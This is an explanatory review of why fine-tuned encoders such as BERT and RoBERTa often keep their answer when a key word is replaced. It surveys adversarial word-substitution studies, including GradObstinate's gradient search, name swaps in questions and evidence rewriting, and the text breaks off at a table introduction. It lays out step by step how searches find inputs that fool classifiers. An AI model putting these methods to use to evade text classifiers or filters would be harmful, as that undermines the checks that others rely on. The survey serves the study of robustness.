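# Why fine-tuned language encoders keep their answer when a word is replaced by one of different meaning

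## What it means for a model to ignore a changed word

An encoder is a neural network that processes a whole text at once and turns each piece of it into a vector (a list of numbers). The best-known encoder is BERT, which researchers at Google published in 2018. RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA are closely related. To adapt an encoder to a particular task, such as judging whether a film review is favourable, engineers add a small output layer and fine-tune the whole network, which means training it further on labelled examples of that task.

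Fine-tuned encoders do well on ordinary test sets, but they often give the same output after an important word is replaced with an unrelated or even opposite one. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) asked a BERT model what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack. The model gave the correct answer from the accompanying passage, San Mateo, with a probability of 0.98. When they replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer", the model still answered San Mateo, with a probability of 0.99, although the passage contains no answer to the new question.

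Researchers mostly call this behaviour undersensitivity. They disagree about its cause, partly because they differ on what counts as a case of it, so the term needs a careful definition. How the model works also needs careful explanation, because several of the proposed causes involve different parts of it.

### From a text to a label

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the design that later encoders largely follow. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. It also puts a classification marker before the text and, if the task involves two texts, a separator marker between them.

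Each token then gets an embedding, which is the sum of three learned vectors for the token itself, its position, and which of the two texts it belongs to. In the smaller version of BERT, each vector has 768 numbers. If one single-token word replaces another, only the first vector changes.

The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller BERT (110 million parameters) and 24 in the larger one (340 million). In every layer, a mechanism called self-attention updates each token's vector with a weighted mixture of all the tokens' vectors, including those to its left and right. The classification marker doesn't represent a word, but by the last layer its vector has incorporated information from every word in the text. For classification, the output layer receives only this vector, called the pooled vector, C.

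The output layer is linear. It holds one weight vector w_k for each label k, and the score of that label is the dot product z_k = w_k · C. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The model's output is the label with the highest probability. In question answering, the output is instead a stretch of the passage. The model learns a "start" vector and an "end" vector, compares each with the final vector of every token in the passage, and applies the softmax across tokens instead of labels.

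With two labels, the decision depends on the sign of the score (w₁ − w₂) · C. Suppose replacing a word moves the pooled vector from C to C + d. The label flips only if (w₁ − w₂) · d has the opposite sign to the original score and is larger in magnitude. A large d can therefore leave the label unchanged, either because d is mostly perpendicular to w₁ − w₂ or because the original score was far from zero.

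*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) makes a related distinction for image classifiers. Two inputs can produce the same vector at some layer, the same scores, or only the same label. Identical vectors at a layer guarantee identical scores, and identical scores guarantee an identical label, but the converse does not hold in either case. An experiment that checks only the label therefore does not show how much the change to the input altered the vectors or scores.

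An encoder's parameters come from two rounds of training. The first, masked-language-model pretraining, hides some of the tokens in a large body of text and adjusts the network to predict them from the surrounding words. Because this requires no human labels, the text can run to billions of words.

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters, adds only an output layer, and adjusts all the parameters to reduce the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model assigns to the correct label y. The loss depends only on this probability, not on how the model computed it.

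### The tasks

Four tasks turn up again and again in this literature.

- **Sentiment classification.** The input is a single text, often a sentence from a film review, and the label is positive or negative. The usual dataset is SST-2.
- **Paraphrase identification.** The input is a pair of sentences and the label records whether they mean the same. MRPC and Quora Question Pairs are the common datasets; the second consists of questions from the website Quora.
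- **Natural language inference (NLI).** The input is a premise and a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis is true given the premise, contradiction if it is false, and neutral if the premise does not settle the matter. SNLI and MNLI are the main datasets.
- **Question answering.** The input is a passage and a question. SQuAD has over 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, each with its answer in the paragraph, and SQuAD2.0 adds more than 43,000 that the paragraph does not answer, for which the correct output is "no answer".

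### A definition

Let f be the model and O a human judge who gives any input its correct label. Let s be the original input and s' the edited one. The model is undersensitive to the edit when

f(s') = f(s), but O(s') ≠ O(s).

Oversensitivity is the mirror image: the output changes and the correct label does not.

*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) adds the condition that the model labels the original input correctly, f(s) = O(s). Then f(s') = f(s) = O(s) ≠ O(s'), so the unchanged output must be an error. Otherwise, a model could wrongly label an entailment as a contradiction, and an edit that made the pair a real contradiction would make the unchanged output correct.

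They also require s' to come from a fixed set of permitted edits. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain why some limit is necessary. Without one, any unrelated input that the model mislabels could count as an edit of s. They study images (in one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5), but they also exclude any input that their judge declares unlabelable, a condition that seems even more useful for text. Putting a random word into a sentence can easily leave it with no clear label, and then it is hard to say what the model should have done.

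In *Gradient-Based Word Substitution for Obstinate Adversarial Examples Generation in Language Models* (2023), which introduces GradObstinate, O returns the meaning of a sentence, whereas in Chen and colleagues' definition it returns the label, so the paper's second condition is weaker than theirs even after a misprint is corrected. The paper prints the condition as O(s') = O(s), which is clearly a slip because the heading beside it is "Different Semantics".

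### Changed word, changed sentence, changed label

A replacement can change the meaning of a word, the meaning of the sentence, and the correct label. A change in the word's meaning does not always change the sentence's meaning, and a change in the sentence's meaning does not always change the correct label, though people often treat the three changes as the same.

In an invented NLI pair, the premise is "A woman in a red coat is filling in a form" and the hypothesis is "A woman is filling in a form", so the label is entailment. A sentiment example is the review "The young lead is wonderful, even when the pace slows down", which is positive.

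| What changes | Edit to the NLI pair | Edit to the review | Correct labels after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word only | "in" → "out" in the hypothesis | "down" → "up" | Entailment; positive |
| The word and the sentence | "red" → "blue" in the premise | "young" → "old" | Entailment; positive |
| The word, the sentence and the label | "woman" → "man" in the hypothesis | "wonderful" → "dreadful" | Contradiction; negative |

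"In" and "out" are opposites, but filling in a form and filling out a form are the same activity. Changing the coat to blue changes the scene, but not whether the woman is filling in a form. A model should change its output only for the edit in the bottom row and keep it for the other four. The NLI label in the bottom row assumes, as NLI datasets generally do, that both sentences describe the same scene.

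Experimenters know that changing a word's meaning does not always change the correct answer. Chen and colleagues give the example of a premise that begins "the weather is great" and then recommends going out and having fun. Changing "great" to "bad" does not affect whether it entails that "we should have some outdoor activities", because that depends on the recommendation. They exclude neutral NLI pairs, where a swap can easily leave the label unchanged. If the premise is that a man is cooking, "a tall man is cooking" and "a short man is cooking" are both neutral. In the paraphrase task they edit only pairs that start out as duplicates, since swapping in an antonym will hardly ever make two different questions mean the same thing.

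In question answering, the correct output after a name in the question has changed is usually "no answer", which a model trained on the original SQuAD cannot give. Welbl and colleagues tested such a model and found it even more vulnerable than one trained on SQuAD2.0, but they warn that the result is hard to interpret.

### Kinds of replacement

The most obvious way to change a label with one word is to use an antonym. Chen and colleagues take antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and allow one per input. In one of their examples, the premise is that employers are still driving, and the hypothesis is that employers have continued to operate motor vehicles. When "employee" replaces "employers" in the hypothesis, BERT still outputs entailment, and the probability it gives that label rises from 99.3% to 99.5%. This method can't replace most names and many ordinary nouns, because they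 have no antonym.

Welbl and colleagues edit questions in two ways. The first replaces a name with another name of the same type, so that "Who patronized the monks in Italy?" asks about Las Vegas instead. The second replaces any word with another of the same part of speech, so that "patronized" becomes "betrayed". They inspected 100 successful edits of each type by hand and found that 84% of the entity edits changed the correct answer or made the question unanswerable, compared with 51% of the part-of-speech edits. Among the part-of-speech edits, 24% were incoherent, 15% had the same correct answer as before, and 10% were ungrammatical.

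A random word is chosen from the vocabulary regardless of the word it replaces. In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) went further and randomised whole utterances. They concluded that one of their dialogue systems used nothing in the language except entity names.

Finally, a searched substitution is a word that an algorithm picks because it leaves the output unchanged. GradObstinate, for instance, searches the model's whole vocabulary and finds that "burg" can replace "yoga" in "The women are doing yoga". Searching can also be combined with the other kinds of substitution. Welbl and colleagues draw their candidates from lists of entities or words, then search these for one that makes the original answer more probable.

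Experiments commonly report the unchanged-prediction rate, the share of edited inputs on which the output stays the same. With random replacements, this rate estimates how often a typical replacement has no effect on the output. When an algorithm searches for replacements that have no effect, the rate instead estimates how often the candidates include at least one, which is a much easier condition to meet.

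### Where the names come from

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, introduced the word "overstability" for a model's failure to distinguish a sentence that answers a question from one that merely shares words with it. Their test does not fit the definition above because, judged by inputs and outputs alone, it shows oversensitivity. They took a question about a division of the broadcaster ABC that handles domestic television, changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign", turned the result into a statement with a made-up answer, and added it to the end of the passage. The correct answer to the original question stayed the same, but the models, all of them older than BERT, often switched to the made-up one.

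Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the same mislabelled input can count as either kind of failure, depending on which original you compare it with. Jia and Liang compared the sentence about NBC with a sentence about ABC that would have answered the question, and the models treated the two as equivalent.

Later work moved to direct comparisons. Niu and Bansal kept the term over-stability and tested it with "Should-Change" edits, such as replacing "install" with "uninstall". A dialogue system should respond differently after such an edit, whatever the right response might be. Jacobsen and colleagues wrote of "excessive invariance" in image models, and Welbl and colleagues' term was "undersensitivity". Chen and colleagues found the existing names confusing and proposed "obstinate" for inputs on which a model wrongly keeps its output and "fickle" for those on which it wrongly changes it.

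### The explanations on offer

One view is that the tests themselves produce much of the effect, because they count edits that never changed the correct label and search for words that make no difference. The shortcut view is that training reinforces any feature that predicts the label, so once a model relies on an easy one, training does little to make it use the rest of the input. The memorisation view is that the model has stored particular training examples, or recurring links between phrases and labels, and an edited input still resembles what it stored. Another explanation is over-parameterisation, since a network big enough to fit every training label, even random ones, can do so without learning which words should matter. Pretraining may also contribute, if it gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, as may robustness training, which teaches a model to keep its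 output when words change. These accounts differ most clearly on what happens inside the network, where the replaced word may be lost before it reaches the pooled vector, or may be represented there but have no effect on the label.

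## What word-replacement experiments have found

*Gradient-Based Word Substitution for Obstinate Adversarial Examples Generation in Language Models*, by Wang, Shi and Zhang, reports the GradObstinate experiments, in which an algorithm searched the whole vocabulary for replacements that leave a fine-tuned encoder's output unchanged. It found one for about nine inputs in ten, and for nearly all inputs on some tasks. Searches limited to plausible names succeed on roughly a third to a half of questions. When researchers rewrote the evidence by hand so that the right answer changed, the most accurate encoder they tested still gave its old answer in more than a quarter of the cases it had first got right. These figures measure rather different things, so interpreting each one requires knowing how the experiment was set up.

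### Searching the whole vocabulary

GradObstinate first decides which word to replace. It uses integrated gradients, a method that divides a model's output among the parts of its input. The method starts from a blank baseline, here a text of the same length made of neutral reference tokens, and moves in a straight line to the real input. Along the way it adds up how steeply the output rises with each number in the input. For number i of an input x with baseline x′, the attribution is

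IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where f is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. Summing over all the numbers that represent a word gives one value for that word, and GradObstinate targets the word with the highest value. The sign counts, so a word that pushed strongly against the output does not rank as important.

The top-ranked word is often not one a reader would pick. Wang and colleagues found, to their surprise, that most of their targets were punctuation marks, pronouns, adverbs and determiners such as "the", and that verbs seldom ranked first. Replacing a full stop with a noun damages a sentence but need not change what it is about.

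The search for a replacement then runs as follows.

1. Write the target word as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, which is 1 for the word itself and 0 everywhere else.
2. Add random noise to every entry, keeping each noise value between −1 and 1. The model now receives a weighted blend of all the embeddings in its vocabulary at that position, instead of the embedding of one word.
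3. Compute the cross-entropy between the output on this blend and the output on the original text, and move each noise value a small fixed step in the direction that lowers it.
4. Repeat until the model gives its original output, or for at most 1,000 steps.
5. Pick the token with the largest entry and put it into the text.
6. Discard the result if WordNet lists the new word as a synonym, or if the language model GPT-2, asked whether the two sentences are semantically similar, does not answer "no".

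The search stops as soon as the blend produces the original output. If the model is already insensitive at that position, this can happen at the first step, and the chosen word then depends heavily on the random start. Step 5 can also undo a success, because the real word differs from the blend the search found. The final rate is based on real words and counts an input as a success if at least one of ten random restarts works, so it is higher than the rate for a single try.

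Step 6 uses GPT-2 instead of a human judge. GPT-2 dates from 2019, before developers trained such models to follow instructions, so its output is weak evidence that a sentence's meaning has changed, and even weaker evidence that the correct label has changed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the correct label may not have changed in some of their examples.

The researchers fine-tuned a different encoder for each of four text datasets, using up to 10,000 training and 10,000 held-out examples from each. The encoders included DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. When the input was a pair of texts, they edited only one: the first sentence in MRPC, the hypothesis in SNLI and the question in SQuAD. For comparison, they also tried to replace the target word with an antonym.

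| Dataset | Encoder | Antonym, training / held-out (%) | GradObstinate, training / held-out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | ELECTRA | 50.80 / 50.08 | 99.51 / 97.53 |
| MRPC | ALBERT | 0.85 / 0.58 | 96.60 / 95.77 |
| SNLI | DistilBERT | 32.26 / 24.13 | 95.08 / 95.08 |
| SQuAD | RoBERTa | 5.80 / 5.22 | 91.86 / 89.32 |

The paper is inconsistent about some of these numbers. Its appendix gives 99.51% for MRPC and 96.60% and 95.77% for SST-2, so the two datasets appear to have been swapped, and it gives the SNLI test figure as 94.51%. These discrepancies matter little for the one-word results, since every figure involved is above 94%, but they make comparisons between tasks less reliable. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rate on SQuAD to the difficulty of question answering. However, they tested each encoder on only one task, so the experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from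 the possibility that RoBERTa is harder to fool than ALBERT.

The antonym baseline's success rate on MRPC is only 0.58%, probably because most of the target words have no antonym and the baseline could not edit them. ALBERT is unlikely to have changed its output for 99% of antonyms, because in a separate test with arbitrary fixed replacements, described further on, it kept its output every time over thousands of examples. The gap between the two methods on MRPC therefore probably reflects how many edits each could make more than how ALBERT treats those edits.

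Replacing more words usually lowered the success rate. On SNLI training examples it fell from 95.08% with one word to 81.63% with five and 59.47% with ten, and the test examples ended at almost the same point, 59.30%. SQuAD fell much further, from 89.32% to 18.30% on validation questions, although the figures for more than four words come from only the first 1,000 examples. Going by the appendix's labels, the ten-word rate on held-out examples was 87.88% for MRPC and 93.35% for SST-2. (The SST-2 rate crept up on training examples and down on test examples, which Wang and colleagues put down to memorisation.)

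One reason for the difference may be the number of possible outputs. An SNLI model outputs one of three labels, while a SQuAD model can output any span of the passage, so the SQuAD model is much less likely to give its original answer by chance.

Over 77% of SNLI hypotheses have ten words or fewer, so ten replacements change every word in those hypotheses. For the premise "Four young girls playing in the water", the search changed the hypothesis "Four girls are swimming" to "· devices Additional Game groundwork", and DistilBERT still output entailment, which is wrong. In another case, "A doctor is studying" became "ZEledge quicker rave" and the output stayed neutral. Neutral is a defensible label for gibberish, and about a third of SNLI pairs start out neutral, so the 59% includes a fair number of cases in which the model arguably made no mistake.

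### Replacing names and words in questions

Welbl and colleagues replaced words under tighter rules than Wang and colleagues later used, requiring each replacement to match the original's entity type or part of speech. The search by Welbl and colleagues needed only the model's output probabilities, not its gradients. Wang and colleagues left this work out of their comparison, mistakenly saying that it changed the order of sentences.

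The search runs for at most ρ steps. At each step it tries up to η replacements, drawn at random from the list for the relevant entity type or part of speech, and then continues from the five best edits so far. The lists came from the Wikipedia paragraphs in SQuAD2.0's training set and averaged 5,126 names per entity type and 2,337 words per part of speech. Welbl and colleagues left out categories such as determiners, prepositions and question words, where a swap tends to change little or break the grammar. With η = 256 and ρ = 6, the search can make up to 5 × 6 × 256 = 7,680 calls to the model for one question.

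An edited input x′ counts as a success only if

P(ŷ | x′) > P(ŷ | x)

where ŷ is the model's answer to the original input x. This is stricter than asking for the same output, because an edit that leaves the answer in place but makes it slightly less probable does not count. The search stops at the first success. It skips questions for which the model already outputs "no answer", since an edit would probably leave them unanswerable.

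The larger BERT, fine-tuned on SQuAD2.0, gave exactly the reference answer on 73.0% of questions it had not seen in training. When the search on this model was limited to one replacement and 32 candidates, swapping words of the same part of speech succeeded on more than 60% of questions, and swapping names succeeded on 34%. Larger searches raised these rates to 95% and 54.7%. On NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles, name swaps succeeded against the smaller BERT on 37.3% of questions in the largest search.

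Not all of these successes are model errors, since only 51% of the part-of-speech edits and 84% of the name edits passed the hand check. The remaining name edits split fairly evenly between bad grammar, incoherence and questions whose answer had not changed. Multiplying the success rates by these shares gives about 48% for part-of-speech edits and 46% for name edits, so the large gap almost disappears. Both estimates are rough and may be too low, because the search stopped at its first hit. If that edit was faulty, there could still have been a valid one further down the list.

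The model's original answer had an average probability of 72.9% on vulnerable questions and 83.8% on the others, and it matched the reference exactly on only 56.4% of the vulnerable ones. The success criterion may explain part of this, since an answer that starts at 99% has little room to rise. But the results also suggest that undersensitivity is concentrated in questions the model already answers poorly. Questions containing the names of countries and cities were especially vulnerable, and Welbl and colleagues suggest that such names have similar embeddings.

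Questions beginning with "what" made up 56.4% of those on which the search failed and 42.1% of those on which it succeeded. A "where" question can often be answered by finding a place name in the passage, while the word "what" gives little indication of the kind of answer required. Welbl and colleagues think the model may have had to use more of the question when it began with "what".

BERT's output usually changes when its question is replaced with a completely different one. Welbl and colleagues searched SQuAD2.0's training questions for replacements that left the output unchanged and rarely found any. In one exception, BERT answered "What religion were the Normans?" with "Catholic orthodoxy" at a probability of 0.78. Replacing it with a question about the type of proof system that defines IP and AM, which are terms from computer science, raised the probability of the same answer to 0.84.

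### The same replacement in other sentences and other models

A replacement that leaves the output unchanged in one sentence may not do so in others. Wang and colleagues tested this by taking word pairs that GradObstinate had produced, replacing the first word with the second wherever it occurred in a dataset, and counting the unchanged outputs. Because they did not run a new search for each sentence, these counts are closer to an ordinary unchanged-prediction rate than the earlier figures are. Some of their results follow.

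| Replacement | Encoder it came from | ALBERT on MRPC | DistilBERT on SNLI | RoBERTa on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yoga" → "burg" | DistilBERT | no examples | 162 of 231 | 10 of 11 |
| "people" → "async" | DistilBERT | 163 of 163 | 45,946 of 47,947 | 1,759 of 1,759 |
| "not" → "settlements" | DistilBERT | 492 of 492 | 4,637 of 8,410 | 166 of 2,666 |
| "scientists" → "sunderland" | ALBERT | 8 of 8 | 58 of 63 | 50 of 96 |
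| "that" → "stefano" | ALBERT | 820 of 820 | 2,879 of 3,146 | 205 of 5,007 |
| "What" → "chieve" | RoBERTa | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 39,356 of 42,319 |
| "American" → "culation" | RoBERTa | 108 of 108 | 449 of 518 | 49 of 1,020 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that these substitutions may work regardless of the context or the model. The DistilBERT results lend this some support, because "async" left the output unchanged in 96% of the examples containing "people". The RoBERTa results fit much less well. "Stefano" worked on 4% of SQuAD examples, and "culation", which originally came from RoBERTa, worked on 5%.

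ALBERT kept its output on every example for every word pair that Wang and colleagues tested, including all 3,541 cases in which "machine" replaced "or". They think this is because paraphrase identification is an easier task that demands less understanding. But a model that gave almost every sentence pair the same label would also produce this result, and they do not report how accurate ALBERT was on unedited pairs.

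The test also lacks a control. Without knowing how often DistilBERT keeps its output when a random word replaces "people", we can't tell whether "async" is special. Many SNLI pairs mention people without the label depending on it, so a random word might well leave the output unchanged nearly every time. Replacing "not" is more informative, because removing a negation often should change the label. DistilBERT kept its output in 55% of those cases and RoBERTa in 6%, but this comparison is also hard to interpret because the models were tested on different tasks.

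Welbl and colleagues compared two encoders on the same task. With name swaps and the largest search, RoBERTa was vulnerable on 34.5% of SQuAD2.0 questions and BERT on 54.7%. BERT was also vulnerable on 90.7% of the questions where RoBERTa was, but only 17.5% of the edits that had worked on RoBERTa also worked on BERT. The two models therefore overlap much more in which questions are vulnerable than in which replacement words work. Some of the contrast with Wang and colleagues' results comes from Welbl and colleagues' stricter criterion, which requires the answer's probability to rise.

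### Training against undersensitivity

Welbl and colleagues tried two ways of making BERT respond to a changed name. Both add edited questions to the training data with "no answer" as the correct output. In data augmentation the edits are random, while in adversarial training a small search looks for edits that currently fool the model. The loss becomes

L_total = L(Ω) + λ · L(Ω′)

where Ω is the original training data, Ω′ is the set of edited questions, and λ sets how much the edited questions count. A value of 0.25 worked best for both methods. The results for the larger BERT on SQuAD2.0 were as follows, with all figures in per cent.

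| Training | Vulnerable, η = 32 | Vulnerable, η = 256 | Vulnerable, new names, η = 256 | Exact match, answerable | Exact match, unanswerable | Exact match, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.0 | 54.7 | 51.7 | 70.1 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
| Data augmentation | 4.5 | 18.9 | 20.7 | 66.1 | 80.7 | 73.4 |
| Adversarial training | 11.0 | 28.3 | 23.8 | 69.0 | 77.1 | 73.0 |

Augmenting the training data with random edits reduced vulnerability more than adversarial training, which used edits found by search. Welbl and colleagues suspect that adversarial training overfitted to the edits its search found. Neither method eliminated the vulnerability, and the augmented model's rate rose from 4.5% to 18.9% as the search used to test it grew. The methods ranked the same way on NewsQA, where vulnerability was 37.3% with standard training, 29.1% with adversarial training and 20.8% with augmentation.

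When Welbl and colleagues repeated the search with names not used in training, the rates were similar, so the improvement did not come only from learning which names had appeared in the edits. However, the augmented model scored four points lower on answerable questions and nearly five points higher on unanswerable ones. Some of its new resistance may therefore come from being more likely to output "no answer" in general, rather than from closer use of the name in the question.

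Welbl and colleagues also ran a test in which "no answer" was never the right output. They trained the smaller BERT on passages that contained only one candidate of the right type, such as a single date for a "when" question, so the model could find the answer without using the rest of the question. They then tested it on passages with several candidates. Augmentation raised exact-match accuracy from 48.9% to 58.4% on dates, from 38.7% to 48.7% on numbers and from 55.9% to 59.1% on people. A model trained on both kinds of passage reached about 70% on all three, so augmentation closed only part of the gap. Still, it made the model use more of the question without any change to the network's design.

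The augmented model also did somewhat better on the misleading added sentences that Welbl and colleagues took from Jia and Liang. Exact-match accuracy rose from 61.3% to 64.0% on the harder of the two sets and from 70.1% to 70.2% on the other.

### Removing or rewriting the evidence

Deleting words is another way to test whether a model depends on them. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) used integrated gradients to analyse three question-answering systems, one each for images, tables and passages of text, and found that the systems often ignored important words in the question. Their overstability test drops words from the questions and measures how much of the system's accuracy remains.

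The best-known results from Mudrakarta and colleagues show the opposite failure, oversensitivity, in which a system gives up a correct answer. They used the attributions to find unimportant words that a system relied on, then built questions to exploit them. Accuracy fell from 61.1% to 19% on questions about images and from 33.5% to 3.3% on questions about tables. It makes sense for both failures to occur in one system, since a model that gets its answer from incidental words will react to changes in those words and not to changes in the ones that matter. The paper appeared several months before BERT, so undersensitivity does not require a pretrained encoder.

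Chaturvedi, Bhar and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering*, edited the passage instead of the question. They tested a smaller and a larger version each of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet (another pretrained transformer) on CoQA, which has conversations about stories, and HotpotQA, whose questions draw on two Wikipedia paragraphs. In both datasets, human annotators had marked the text that supports each answer.

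The first intervention deletes that evidence, after which the model should output "unknown". These models answer most questions by selecting words from the passage, and the deletion often removes those words too, so Chaturvedi and colleagues put the answer back at the end. For the question of where Alan goes after work, "Alan works in an office. He goes to a nearby park after work" becomes "Alan works in an office. park." In a second version, GPT-3.5 wrote a full sentence containing the answer words. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each of the larger models still produced the original reference answer.

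| Dataset and model | Evidence present | Evidence deleted, answer words added | Evidence deleted, new sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, BERT | 72.1 | 57.8 | 46.3 |
| CoQA, RoBERTa | 77.3 | 55.7 | 32.0 |
| HotpotQA, BERT | 59.6 | 53.8 | 54.2 |
| HotpotQA, RoBERTa | 64.5 | 70.0 | 18.4 |

RoBERTa did better on HotpotQA without the evidence than with it. The stray answer words at the end of the passage presumably revealed the answer, since RoBERTa's score fell to 18.4% when they appeared in a normal sentence. BERT's score hardly changed between the two versions, so the stray words can't explain its results. HotpotQA has no questions with an unknown answer, and only about 1% of CoQA's training questions have one, so standard fine-tuning gave the models little or no practice in responding that the answer is unknown, which was the correct output without the evidence.

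BERT and RoBERTa learned quickly when Chaturvedi and colleagues added passages without the evidence, labelled "unknown", to the training data. The models then gave the original answer on only about 5% of such passages in CoQA and under 1% in HotpotQA, while their scores on intact passages changed by no more than 1.5 points. But the larger BERT had partly learned to detect the stray words. When a full sentence replaced those words, it still gave the original answer on 32.9% of CoQA questions, compared with 5.7% for the larger RoBERTa.

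Deleting the evidence had little effect on the direction of the classification marker's final vector after standard training, but a much larger one after the extra training. Chaturvedi and colleagues compared the vectors from before and after the deletion using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In the larger BERT on CoQA, the average similarity was 0.98 after standard training and 0.42 after the extra training. In the larger RoBERTa, it fell from 0.88 to 0.47.

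The second intervention comes closest to the definition of undersensitivity because it guarantees that the correct answer changes. Chaturvedi and colleagues rewrote the evidence by hand for 275 yes/no questions from CoQA and 159 from HotpotQA, so that "yes" became "no" or the reverse. All of the HotpotQA edits changed entities, for example from "American" to "Australian". The researchers did not search for edits that the models would miss.

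| Dataset and model | Correct on the original (%) | Correct on the edited version (%) | Correct on both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, BERT | 84.7 | 65.1 | 52.0 |
| CoQA, RoBERTa | 94.2 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| HotpotQA, BERT | 71.1 | 39.0 | 10.1 |
| HotpotQA, RoBERTa | 84.9 | 62.3 | 49.1 |

These results are again for the larger models. On CoQA, RoBERTa answered about 259 of the original questions correctly and failed to switch its answer on 73 of them, or 28%. BERT did far worse on HotpotQA. It got both versions right for only one question in ten, compared with the one in four expected from tossing a coin for each version. To score that low, it must have given the same answer to both versions most of the time.

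The kind of edit mattered too. In about 25 of the CoQA cases, Chaturvedi and colleagues only had to add or remove a "no" or "not", and the models generally switched their answers. Only 6 of RoBERTa's 73 failures involved such edits. The rest involved changes such as turning a kicked-in door into an open one, which left the possibility that the killers "had been invited in". The model then has to infer that the new text is incompatible with a break-in. Missing that inference is not quite the same as ignoring a word, so the 28% may overstate undersensitivity to single words. Training on deleted evidence made no significant difference to these results.

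In their last experiment, Chaturvedi and colleagues removed nearly all of this difficulty. They wrote 130 one-sentence stories such as "The blue car was standing in front of a red house" and asked whether each object was blue and whether it was red, so the correct answer depended on a single colour word. The smaller BERT answered "no" to all 520 questions and the smaller RoBERTa to 99% of them, while the larger BERT got 95.2% right and the larger RoBERTa 99.4%. When the question was rephrased as "Was there a red car?", the larger BERT's accuracy fell to 77.3% and the smaller one's rose from 50% to 69.4%. Whether BERT used the colour depended partly on how the question was phrased, even with sentences this simple.

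## The view that the tests create much of the effect

The success rates in the word-replacement experiments may be accurate without showing that encoders often ignore words that matter. A search may succeed mainly because it tries many replacements. The edits it finds may not change the correct label, or may produce text that has no correct label. When several words support a label, a model should keep that label after one of them changes. Together these points explain most of the gap between GradObstinate's success rates of 90% or more and the much lower error rates in tests where people have checked the new labels.

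### Ten tries at each input

GradObstinate's success rates allow ten tries at each input. Suppose that a random word leaves the output unchanged with probability p, and that the tries are independent. Then all ten fail with probability (1 − p)^10, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^10

With p = 0.26, the search would succeed 95% of the time, the rate it reached on SNLI. A model that picked one of the three NLI labels at random after every edit would have p = 1/3, and the search would succeed against it 98% of the time. Welbl and colleagues' smallest search tried 32 candidates per question. By the same arithmetic, its success rates of 60% for part-of-speech swaps and 34% for name swaps require p to be only 0.028 and 0.013.

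These values of p are minimums, because the formula treats all inputs alike. If p were 0.05 for half of the inputs and 0.47 for the other half, the average would still be 0.26, but the search would succeed on only 70% of inputs. Gradients also steer the real search towards the original output, and all ten restarts share the same sentence, target word and model, so if one restart fails on an input, others probably will too. An experimenter could separate these influences by putting ten random words in the same position and counting how often at least one worked. *Gradient-Based Word Substitution for Obstinate Adversarial Examples Generation in Language Models* reports no such control.

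The paper's closest test uses fixed word pairs, including 22 that the search had found for ALBERT on paraphrases. Since these words came from another model and task, they are fairly close to arbitrary for DistilBERT on SNLI. Nineteen of the target words occurred in SNLI, and for each of them DistilBERT kept its output at least 60% of the time. Replacing "them" with "amphitheater", for instance, left the output unchanged in 1,428 of 2,258 cases.

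Most one-word edits seem to leave DistilBERT's output unchanged the first time, so repeated tries aren't needed to explain the SNLI result. This doesn't settle whether the output should have changed. Repetition and search probably matter more on SQuAD, where the same "amphitheater" swap worked on RoBERTa in only 16 of 582 cases. Even there, the rate depends heavily on the word, since putting "deflect" in place of "another" worked in 500 of 588.

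### Edits that leave the correct label alone

GradObstinate's GPT-2 filter checked only for a change of meaning, so even a perfect filter of this kind would have let through many edits that don't change the correct label. *MERGE* (2025), an NLI test that replaces words while trying to preserve the label, includes clear examples of such edits. In one, the premise is that a yellow dog is running in a field near a mountain, and the hypothesis is that a yellow dog is running outdoors. Changing "yellow" to "teenage" in both sentences alters their meaning, but the premise still entails the hypothesis. GradObstinate changed only the hypothesis, which is more likely to affect the label, so *MERGE* shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

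Even edits designed to change the label often fail to produce the intended one. *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (2020) used grammatical rules to edit NLI pairs and infer their new labels. When three experts labelled 100 of the edited pairs, they agreed with 92% of the inferred labels for edits meant to preserve the label, but with only 76% for edits meant to change it. GradObstinate had no rule linking a replacement to a new label, so a smaller share of its replacements probably change the correct label.

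Many of its replacements weren't words. On SNLI and SQuAD, the most frequent substitutes for words such as "man", "dog" and "What" included the start-of-text marker and several unprintable tokens. Replacing "dog" with one of these is closer to deleting the word than to naming a different animal, and a hypothesis with a word missing may well still follow from its premise.

### Sentences with no correct label

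A classifier always outputs the most probable of its labels, even for nonsense that a human judge could decline to label. Keeping the old label for such an input is no more wrong than choosing another.

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, measured how encoders respond to such text. They fine-tuned the smaller RoBERTa on five datasets and applied nine transformations meant to leave no correct label. Some of these depend on a token's importance, which they estimated from the dot product of its embedding and the gradient of the loss. When the input was a pair of texts, they changed only one. The table gives the percentage of outputs that stayed the same, except for CopySort and CopyOne, where it gives the percentage labelled entailment because the new text is made from the other text in the pair.

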